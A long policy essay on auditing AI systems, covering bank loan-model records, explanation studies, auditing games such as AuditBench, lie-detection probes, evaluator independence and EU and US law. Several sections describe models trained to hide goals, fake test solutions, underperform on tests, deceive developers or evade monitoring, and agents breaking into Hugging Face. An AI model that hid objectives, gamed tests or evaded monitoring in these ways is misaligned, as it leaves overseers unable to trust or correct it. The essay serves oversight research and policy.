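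Contracts and logs could close most of this gap. The terms below are suggestions, and the periods are examples.

| What the bank needs | Who usually has it | Contract term or log entry |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version | Supplier | A version number with every answer, and 60 days' notice of any change |
| The ability to rerun a decision | Supplier | Access to retired versions for two years, or reruns on request |
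| Full prompt, retrieved documents and settings | Bank or software company | The bank logs the complete request as the model received it |
| Thresholds and later processing | Bank or software company | A dated copy of the rules with each decision |
| The reviewer's part | Bank | What the reviewer saw, decided and changed, and how long it took |
| Faults that others have found | Supplier | A warning within 14 days, including any credible interpretability finding |
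| Evidence from activations | Supplier | An agreed test on cases the bank chooses, with an independent auditor able to check the result |

The requirement to warn customers may be the most useful contract term for interpretability findings. Without it, a supplier could learn from a researcher that its model infers ethnicity and have no obligation to tell its customers. Suppliers will probably resist these terms, because keeping old models available costs money and a written warning could help someone sue them. From December 2027, Article 25 of the AI Act will give some help to EU banks that count as providers, by requiring a written agreement with suppliers on the information and technical access the banks need.

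A bank running downloaded weights usually has no contract beyond a licence, but it can keep what it needs to examine its decisions later. If it saves one copy of the weights and every complete request, it can recompute the model's activations, apart from small numerical differences between computers, and run probes that had not been invented when it made the decision. This takes much less storage than saving the activations themselves. If a model has 32 layers and 4,096 activations per layer for each piece of text, an application 2,000 pieces long produces about half a gigabyte of activations at two bytes per number, so 24,000 applications a year would need more than 12 terabytes. The weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes.

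A bank that uses a hosted model can at least detect unannounced changes by running the same 500 invented applications every week. If about 3% of the recommendations normally change from one run to the next, the bank should expect around 15 changes. If 40 change, the cause is almost certainly something other than chance, and the bank should repeat its full tests before relying on the model again.

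The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping records is too short for many disputes. US lenders must keep most consumer applications and related records for 25 months under Regulation B, and applicants have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Keeping everything for five years creates privacy risks, so the bank should limit access to the records and delete them when the period ends.

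### Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Even with complete records, the bank has to turn them into something an applicant can use. Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, tested whether written rules lead developers to produce good explanations. Their 194 participants were graduate students on a course in software engineering and machine learning, most with some professional or research experience. Each spent about eight hours explaining a device that screens photographs for diabetic eye disease. They wrote one explanation of the device in general and one of an individual result. The researchers analysed the first as an explanation for nurses and the second as one for patients.

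In the first experiment, 124 participants received either a one-sentence policy or a detailed list of requirements. The researchers also varied the purpose stated in the policy. Neither difference had much effect on compliance. In the second experiment, the other 70 participants received the detailed policy and knew that their grade depended on following it. Compliance rose for most requirements, but only 20% stated which personal data the device used, and 47% explained how to report misuse or harm.

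The explanations remained poor. Nahar and colleagues judged that 88% would probably make little sense to readers without machine learning expertise. Nearly all the individual explanations in the first experiment highlighted parts of the eye photograph, but almost half didn't say what the highlighting meant. One participant printed a row of numbers showing how much each pixel along the top of the image had contributed. Only four of the individual explanations passed a test for the eighth-grade reading level that the policy required. Participants in the first experiment often said they had complied with the policy when they plainly hadn't.

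The one improvement from grading was that more participants explained how the device fitted into a patient's care, probably because the policy made them write about limitations and harm. A rule can make developers include information that somebody can check for, but it seems much less able to make them write clearly.

The participants had little training in writing for patients and no access to medical staff, whereas a bank employs people to write to customers. The researchers also judged the explanations themselves instead of testing them on nurses or patients. Still, "clear and meaningful" in Article 86 gives a bank's engineers even less guidance than the detailed policy gave these students. A bank could show a draft letter to 20 customers, rather than judge it internally, and ask each one why the bank refused the loan, what data it used and what to do next. If most of them can't answer,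 the letter isn't clear.

Nahar and colleagues also found that users generally want to know that a model was involved, what data it used and whether outsiders have checked it, but don't want technical detail. Medical staff preferred explanations even shorter than the best ones in the experiment. The bank should therefore give the applicant the reason for its decision and a way to challenge it, and keep interpretability findings on file for its own experts, auditors and courts.

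Professionals can struggle with explanations too. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose patients with severe breathing problems from written cases. Without help, they were right 73% of the time. A standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

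The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anybody aged 80 or over. These lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. When explanations showed the clinicians that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the X-ray, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two figures could easily have been chance. The cases were part of an online survey, so doctors might take more care with real patients. But explanations did little when the model had a consistent fault that its users didn't know about, which is when a deployer most needs them.

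### What a human reviewer can catch

Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR rely on people to correct machines. Some regulators doubt that this works. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, had suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important.

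The loan case shows one reason for doubt. An employee who reads a single refused application sees a modest income, some debt and a recommendation to decline. Nothing looks wrong, because a fair model might have refused the same person. Reading each file more carefully wouldn't help much, since the unfairness becomes visible only when somebody compares hundreds of refusals.

Human review works better for errors that show in a single file, such as a misread salary, and a bank can measure how many of these its reviewers catch. It could add 50 invented applications with wrong recommendations to their normal work. If the reviewers correct ten, the review catches about 20% of such errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10% to 34%. A bank that had assumed 90% would have to change its procedures. It could, for example, ask reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation, though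 this would lose much of the time it bought the model to save.

Accountability isn't enough without review, because a named executive can't correct a refusal that nobody has looked at. The bank needs reviewers for individual mistakes and a separate person who examines approval rates by postcode, reads warnings from researchers and can suspend the model. The Federal Reserve guidance describes this second job as "effective challenge", which requires people with the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to be objective, and the standing to get it changed. The agencies left generative AI out of the guidance, but a bank can still apply the idea to its language model.

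## Can auditors learn more from inside a model, and what can they make happen?

Unlike the person who examines a bank's approval rates, an auditor doesn't work for the bank, so applicants, regulators and other lenders have more reason to trust the result. But an audit is useful only if the auditor can find faults that the firm missed or kept quiet about, and somebody then acts on them. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that looking inside a model helps auditors with some questions and wastes their time on others. Auditors have very little power to make anyone act, and in autumn 2026 they were still negotiating with developers over what they could publish.

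### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a secret aim and test whether people who haven't been told it can find it. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores from its graders and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams identified the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, point to the teams' different levels of access. The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model inputs and read its outputs.

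Four teams is a small sample, however. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, the team without access had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. The game also can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, and searching training data for the examples that caused a bad behavior isn't interpretability.

Sheshadri and colleagues mention a second game from 2025, by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Such games need skilled people, who can play each one only once because afterwards they know the answer.

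### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

AuditBench replaces the human auditors with an AI model so that researchers can repeat the game thousands of times. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. Some versions learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from 40,000 invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained the versions not to confess, using either a milder or a harsher method. Covering every combination of behaviour, teaching method and confession training took 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

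The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses described the hidden behaviour.

With ordinary chat, the auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which didn't look inside the model, raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model fragments of raw text with no chat formatting, so the model continued the text instead of answering as an assistant. A helper model supplied a varied set of fragments. When the auditor had to come up with the fragments itself, it did no better than with chat, mostly because it never used the tool in two thirds of those runs.

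Five tools read or changed the model's activations. How much they helped depended on how the model had learned its behaviour.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training not to confess | Average success with internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | 46.9%, against 40.2% with chat alone |
| Documents | Harsher | 3.5 points below chat alone |
| Conversations | Milder | Within a point of chat alone |
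| Conversations | Harsher | 3.8 points below chat alone |

Steering the models towards honesty made the auditor much less successful, with an overall success rate of 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

An SAE did help with a model that was biased against AI regulation. With chat alone, the auditor found this bias in one run out of 16. With an SAE, which showed active features for regulation and criticism of government, it found the bias in eight. But with either of two black-box tools, it found the bias in 15. Another model faked solutions to programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The SAE gave a strong hint by showing features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behavior. A tool can produce the right clue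 without the auditor drawing the right conclusion, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap.

The 58.0% also needs some caution, as success depended heavily on how the models were trained. On models trained with documents, the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time after the milder training and 82.6% after the harsher. Since its average over all 56 models was 58.0%, it must have succeeded about 31% of the time on those trained with conversations. This gap is not surprising, because a model trained on thousands of documents about its own fault is likely to produce more of them when it continues a piece of text. A fault that arises by accident in a real model will rarely come with such documents. On the hardest group, the models trained more harshly with conversations, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

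The score also doesn't penalize wrong guesses. An auditor that sent a developer ten suspicions would count as successful even if only one was right. A developer deciding whether to delay a release would want to know how often the auditor raises false alarms, but the benchmark doesn't measure this.

Many of the researchers work for Anthropic or took part in its fellows programme, and any developer would benefit if auditors didn't need internal access. But the researchers published the models and the auditing program, so anyone who doubts the result can try to beat it with better internal tools, and a more capable auditor might well succeed. The researchers also expect the gap between tools and their users to narrow as AI auditors improve.

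For now, the results favour using several tools. Petri, an automated program that holds long conversations with a model, found the habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat. Chat was better at finding a model's concern about animal welfare, with 60 runs to Petri's 37. If the runs were independent, one Petri run plus one chat run would find the deference 74% of the time, compared with 46% for two chat runs. The same combination would find the concern about animals 97% of the time.

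### Evidence from the wrong case

An auditor who has found something must write a report that other people can check. In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026), a small AI model wrote 600 reports on 60 passages from AI laws and policies. It always had the passage, but the additional evidence varied across ten conditions. This evidence was sometimes a set of notes on the passage and sometimes a package of readouts, such as SAE labels, from inside a second model, Gemma 2 2B. In one condition, the readouts came from a different passage, and the AI auditor was not told.

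Human reviewers then scored the reports from four of the conditions from 1 to 5. "Grounding" means how firmly a report tied its main claims to the passage, and "misuse" means reading too much into internal evidence or relying on irrelevant evidence.

| Additional evidence | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal readouts | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
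| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports with internal readouts cited an average of 10.13 pieces of evidence, compared with 3.87 for reports with notes. The reports with readouts looked better supported but were less grounded in the passage. Readouts from the wrong passage produced nearly as many citations, 9.65 per report. The auditor cited 93.2% of the relevant SAE labels it received and 95.9% of the irrelevant ones.

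Of the 60 reports with evidence from the wrong passage, 39 scored at least 4 for both correctness and misuse. The auditor could still read the correct passage, so it reached roughly the right conclusion but supported it with irrelevant readouts. Only three of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A reader who checked the conclusions and glanced at the number of citations would have accepted most of these reports.

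Some of these differences come from the study's design. A report with no internal evidence can hardly misuse it, so the 1.00 in the first row was close to guaranteed. The readouts also contained about six times as many items as the notes, which partly explains the extra citations. The auditor's task was to interpret a text it could read directly, so evidence from inside another model had little to add. In an audit of a model's own hidden faults, internal evidence might be the main evidence. The auditor was also a small model, and a good human specialist would surely notice more.

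The control is worth copying. A firm that audits AI models could secretly replace the readouts in one of every twenty files with readouts from another model and see whether its staff notice. If they don't, the firm's clients should not pay extra for the internal evidence.

### Access, data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues studied how much an auditor gains from three resources: access to the model's layers, data (the number of queries or transcripts), and compute (the size of the probe the auditor trains). They varied these resources in three kinds of audit.

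The first was fairness, which they measured as the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups:

Δ = |E[f(x) | A = 1] − E[f(x) | A = 0]|,

where f(x) is the prediction for a person x and A is the group. Using 1,650 small classifiers, they found that more queries cut the average error in the estimated gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large. More access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of outputs, so the outputs already contain what the auditor needs. In a loan audit, if a model approves about 27% of each group, a comparison of 50 applications per group has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. With 5,000 per group, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. Reading activations wouldn't make up for the missing applications.

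In the second audit, the developer could cheat by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different, carefully chosen input. An auditor who saw only the final yes-or-no prediction detected this no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.50 regardless of data and compute. Each further level of access helped except the middle layer, and with all of them the average AUROC was about 0.69. The layer closest to the input helped because it still carried traces of the real input that later layers had lost. In this experiment, the developer handed over the genuine activations for the substituted input. A developer could also try to fake those, though Goyal and colleagues argue that this is harder than changing an answer.

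The third audit used a probe to look for lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output gave nearly all the benefit, and each further layer added 0.01 AUROC or less on average. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probe had an AUROC of 0.90. Adding that one layer raised it to 0.98, or to 0.92 with only 100 transcripts.

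These figures are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When models quietly chose a different answer after a user stated harmful intent, the probes were close to chance on two of the four models. Extra training data often made this worse. The probe may have learned to recognise the effects of being told to lie rather than lying in general. A model that really deceived people would probably do so without being instructed to, so an auditor should not present the 0.98 as evidence that a model is honest.

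### When does looking inside pay?

The four studies fit together once the auditor's question is clear.

| What the auditor wants to know | What helped most |
|---|---|
| Does the model treat two groups differently? | Many test cases |
| Are these the model's real responses? | Activations from early and late layers |
| Is this answer a lie of a familiar kind? | One late layer, plus labelled examples |
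| Does the model have a fault that nobody has named? | Varied prompts, with internal tools as a source of clues |

Access to internals helps most when the question is exact and the auditor has labelled examples, because the auditor can then use a probe to get an answer from the activations. In an open-ended search, auditors have to guess what the fault might be, so their skill limits what they can find. This may be why the teams in the Marks study did well with deep access while the automated auditor in AuditBench gained little from it. The teams were people who also had the training data, while the automated auditor was a small model that could write only 25,000 tokens (pieces of words).

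When a person or an AI model has to read the internal evidence, how it is presented can matter more than how much there is. In Yoo's experiment, readouts were most useful alongside ordinary notes on the passage. In the loan case, an auditor should therefore begin with several thousand pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. Internal evidence becomes valuable later, when the developer publishes a repaired version and the auditor can use a probe the developer never trained against to check whether the new model still represents ethnicity in some form.

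### Levels of access and levels of assurance

Auditors who know what to ask for still need companies to provide it. Two proposals from January 2026 try to give auditors and companies a common vocabulary. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define the term. One of the proposals, by Charnock and colleagues, matches three levels of access to phrases in the code.

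| Level | What the evaluator gets | Phrase in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access, minimal information | "best practice" | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box access, substantial information | "the state of the art" | A large jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box access, comprehensive information | "more innovative" processes | A release that depends on the result |

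The phrase "best practice" is attached to the lowest level of access, so a company could truthfully claim to follow it while showing evaluators only outputs. Charnock and colleagues also count time as part of access. Evaluators have had from less than a week to more than 20 working days before a release. Two outside bodies had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose outputs often mentioned that it seemed to be in a test. Nobody could train a reliable probe for test awareness and check it with suitable controls in so little time, even with access to the weights.

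Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they rely less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation, including how it uses models internally and makes safety decisions. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, the best of current practice, as a baseline for leading models, and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

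These two scales measure different things. An auditor may have complete white-box access to a model and still be unable to tell whether it is the model customers use, or whether the company acted on earlier warnings. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same distinction in its title. A new model version can also make an audit's conclusions misleading within days, so Brundage and colleagues want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change.

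Many of the people behind this proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, and would gain work if companies adopted it. That is a reason to look carefully at how much auditing they recommend, but the distinction between access and assurance is still useful.

### Three researchers, six days and seven questions

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms of the external investigation, which show what an outside investigator can get from a developer under pressure.

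- **Time.** Three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The original plan was two days, and OpenAI invited them back twice.
- **Scope.** They addressed seven agreed questions about what the agents did. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope.
- **Evidence.** They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.
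- **Money.** METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.
- **Publication.** METR could describe the scope and terms in general. OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public.

Goyal and colleagues add that the investigators could not query the main model involved, so they could read what it had done but not test what it would do next time.

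In its private report, METR quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states on the first page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. Including such a statement is a good practice that other auditors could copy, because readers can learn whether the removals matter without learning what was removed.

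METR's staff also knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. No contract term would remove this pressure, because a developer that can refuse the next investigation has some influence over the current one, even if it never threatens to refuse.

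### Who chooses and pays?

Leading developers usually choose who evaluates their models. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to a British safety institute for testing. It had already agreed to admit other evaluators. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but letting developers choose their evaluators seems to weaken oversight, just as letting banks choose their inspectors would.

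Payment creates a similar problem. Suppose an auditor earns £1 million a year from a developer, and reporting a fault makes the developer 30 percentage points less likely to hire it again for the next five years. Reporting the fault then costs the auditor an expected £1.5 million. Staying silent costs it an expected £0.5 million if there is a 10% chance that the fault becomes public and the damage to its reputation costs it £5 million. An honest auditor will report the fault anyway, but over time auditors who stay silent will win more of the work. If somebody else appointed the auditor, most of the £1.5 million would no longer depend on pleasing the developer.

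Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts part of this. It says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic pays Faculty, which it named as its first embedded evaluator and which is the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture. The Next Web reported that Anthropic said this arrangement was not how things should work.

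METR passes the test on money more easily than the test on operations, since it says its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accountants would have to stand aside in such cases. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators are attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.

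In METR's favour, few people understand these models well enough to audit them, and most of them have worked with or near the developers. A rule that excluded everyone with such ties would leave auditors who could not recognise a model that was gaming its tests. To make these ties less harmful, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships, impose waiting periods on people who move between companies and auditors, and standardise contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor. They would also set up a body, modelled on the one that oversees the accounting firms of US public companies, that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Congress is considering a bill that would license independent verification organisations, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) explains.

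### Who may publish?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish.

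According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, the companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, though Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that position by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

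The companies have a real problem, because an embedded evaluator may learn how a developer trains its models and work for a competitor the next year. Safeguards under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. But a trade secret may also be evidence of risk, a person who had dealt with the companies told Reuters.

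Interpretability findings are especially likely to fall into this overlap. To explain that a feature for deception became active during a certain stage of training, an auditor may have to describe the layer, the training method and the data, which competitors would like to know. The auditor can leave out those details and still publish the claim, the error rates, the kind of causal evidence and the model version. The company's board and, where the law allows, a regulator could receive the full report. But the auditor should decide whether the public version is a fair summary, because the company could use a right to remove trade secrets to remove bad news as well.

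Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks people are talking about auditing before the science is ready for it. Companies make few structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way of measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor's verdict would rest largely on private judgement. Cotra would rather the evidence were public, so that other researchers can argue about it and develop standards. This argument is more persuasive because Cotra has experience of such work, as one of the three investigators at OpenAI. Some evidence shouldn't be public because it would help attackers. But public evidence is a better basis for interpretability claims than private opinion, because experts still disagree about what counts as proof.

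Public bodies aren't always more open than companies. In June 2026, Trump administration officials told the US government's AI testing centre to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

### Embedded or outside evaluators?

Anthropic and other companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. But such reviews have no agreed standards, so developers could dictate how outsiders examine their models, according to some experts cited by Reuters.

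Companies are choosing their evaluators. A company could pick a firm with experience in financial controls, then find that the main questions concern the model's training and activations. The first contracts will probably shape later ones, so it matters whether they cover publication, access to internals and the auditor's right to see incident records.

A company can hire evaluators to work inside it or to test from outside. Amodei, as Gyges quotes him, commits to giving embedded evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so that they can examine training as well as finished models. In October, Anthropic said it had started giving a METR team such access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Embedded evaluators can ask staff questions, see failed experiments, and notice problems before release, while the developer can still change what the model learns. But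 there will be few of them, they depend on the company for access, and after months in the same offices they may come to share its assumptions.

There can be more outside auditors, and they can be more independent, but they usually see less. Goyal and colleagues show that seeing less doesn't always matter. An outsider who can query a model many times can audit it for fairness almost as well as someone with full access. For detecting familiar kinds of lie, a developer could give outsiders the activations from one late layer through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. This would give them most of the benefit of full access, with much less risk to the company. Audits of training or internal use, however, need someone on site.

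The two kinds of auditor can also check each other. If embedded evaluators find a feature that seems to track deception, they could give the claim and a set of test cases to an outside team, which would try to reproduce the behaviour using only the model's outputs. If the outside team failed, the embedded team would need to explain why.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. The comparison leaves out that these supervisors have influence mainly because a bank can't send them away and they work for an authority that can impose penalties. An embedded evaluator without those powers is closer to a consultant with extensive access.

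### After an adverse finding

An auditor who finds a serious fault can tell the developer and, if the contract allows, the public. The auditor can also refuse to sign a favourable opinion, or resign. None of these actions stops a release. Whether they have any effect depends on what others have agreed to do when an audit finds a serious fault.

Customers, insurers and governments can attach consequences to an audit without giving the auditor new powers. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI systems and decide which AI risks insurers must cover. An insurer that covers a developer's losses has a reason to read the audit and raise the premium if the findings are bad. A bank can add a contract term that lets it leave without penalty if its supplier has an unresolved adverse finding.

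The developer can also agree, in its contract with the auditor, to respond to any adverse finding in writing within 14 days and not to release the model until its board has read both the finding and the response. The contract could also require the developer to give 60 days' notice and publish its reasons if it ends the auditor's access early. The developer could still release the model over the auditor's objection, but its directors could not later claim they hadn't known about the finding.

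In the loan case, the auditor can examine the published weights without anyone's permission, but needs the bank's records to test the bank's lending decisions. The bank would also pay for the audit and receive the report. If the auditor confirms that postcodes lead the model to refuse some applicants because of their ethnicity, the bank might stop giving the model postcodes and say nothing about earlier refusals.

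To prevent this, before the work starts, the bank and the auditor should agree that the auditor will send any finding of discrimination to the financial regulator after 30 days, whatever the bank has done by then. A bank that expects to pass has little reason to refuse. If it refuses, the auditor should decline the job, and the university researcher should tell the regulator that nobody independent has checked the bank's decisions.

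## What can regulators demand, and should it include evidence from inside models?

In the loan case, the financial regulator doesn't need new powers over AI to follow up the auditor's report. It can order the bank to test pairs of applications that differ only in postcode, which doesn't require reading the model's activations. Laws aimed at AI developers probably wouldn't help, because the main ones cover only the largest models. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion pieces of text takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, using the common estimate of six operations per parameter for each piece. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and California's law has a threshold of 10²⁶.

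Findings about those largest models are harder for regulators to handle, because the harm could be catastrophic and the model's outputs may not reveal the danger beforehand. Suppose a developer is about to release such a model, which has passed every behavioural test and harmed nobody. Its researchers find that features linked to deception become active when the model describes its own work, and that suppressing those features makes it report more mistakes. Neither EU nor Californian law clearly requires the developer to report this finding immediately, though the EU has the power to investigate it.

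### What the law already requires

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to test them with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death or serious damage to property, so the deception finding isn't one. But the finding is evidence about a risk the developer must assess, and ignoring it would neglect that duty.

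The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Signatories must assess the risk of loss of control and send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A signatory that makes the finding after release must update the report if the finding seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable. The code leaves the choice of evaluation methods largely to developers and doesn't require evidence from inside the model.

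The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The article doesn't mention weights or activations, so a developer might contest a demand for them, though the wording seems broad enough to cover them. Article 93 lets the Commission require mitigation if the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model. None of these powers depends on harm having occurred, but the AI Office has to learn of a finding before it can act on it.

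California's SB 53 relies more on disclosure. According to TechBriefly's *California enacts Transparency in Frontier AI Act SB 53* (2025), large developers must publish documents on how they follow safety practices and must report severe incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They face civil penalties if they don't comply. The law also protects employees who report serious risks.

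Its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts. Deception is the only category that requires no harm. It applies when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A feature that becomes active during a report doesn't meet that definition. But if the model had actually evaded monitoring, the same feature could help to show that it had deceived its developer and not just malfunctioned.

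Large developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The finding might appear in these summaries if the developer considers it important enough.

The US federal government has no comparable statute. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models voluntarily for a 30-day review, as two members of Congress explained in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A White House task force has since set a December 31 deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Developers may be under more pressure than "voluntary" suggests, because the same article describes a proposed licensing system as in effect formalising the administration's current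 approach. But an informal system gives a developer no rule for deciding whether it must disclose the deception finding.

### Three bills in Congress

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The table, based mainly on the account by Hashim and colleagues, compares them.

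| Proposal | Who evaluates the models | What the government could do | Effect of the deception finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding safety standards | Under the July version, a duty to report if the catastrophic risk is foreseeable and material |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release | Could be a reason to refuse approval |
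| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block release and issue emergency orders | Evaluators could learn of it before release, and the government could block the model |

The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which its sponsors intended to displace state laws such as SB 53, shows how a law could address risks before they cause harm. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists loss of control as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is injured. Large developers would also have had to report catastrophic risks from their models, including from internal use. The summary defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable, material" risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from causes that include a model evading its developer's control. Trahan published a summary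 of an updated version on November 19, according to Targeted News Service.

The deception finding alone probably wouldn't meet that definition, because hiding mistakes in a report is far from causing 50 deaths. The duty to report would be much clearer if the same features were active when the model disabled its own monitoring. Failing to report could have cost the developer up to $1 million per violation per day.

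The July version also gave the largest developers' verifiers access to unredacted "materials, records, and assessments at any time". A verifier could therefore have read the developer's own interpretability results. The summary doesn't mention a right to run new probes on the model, so a verifier who suspected that the developer had looked in the wrong layer might have been unable to check.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to making internal findings matter before harm occurs, because government staff would test models before the company used them internally and before release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, says the bill would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties. The bill's emergency power would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger", which the deception finding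 doesn't establish. Most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, they would start in July 2028. Developers would probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

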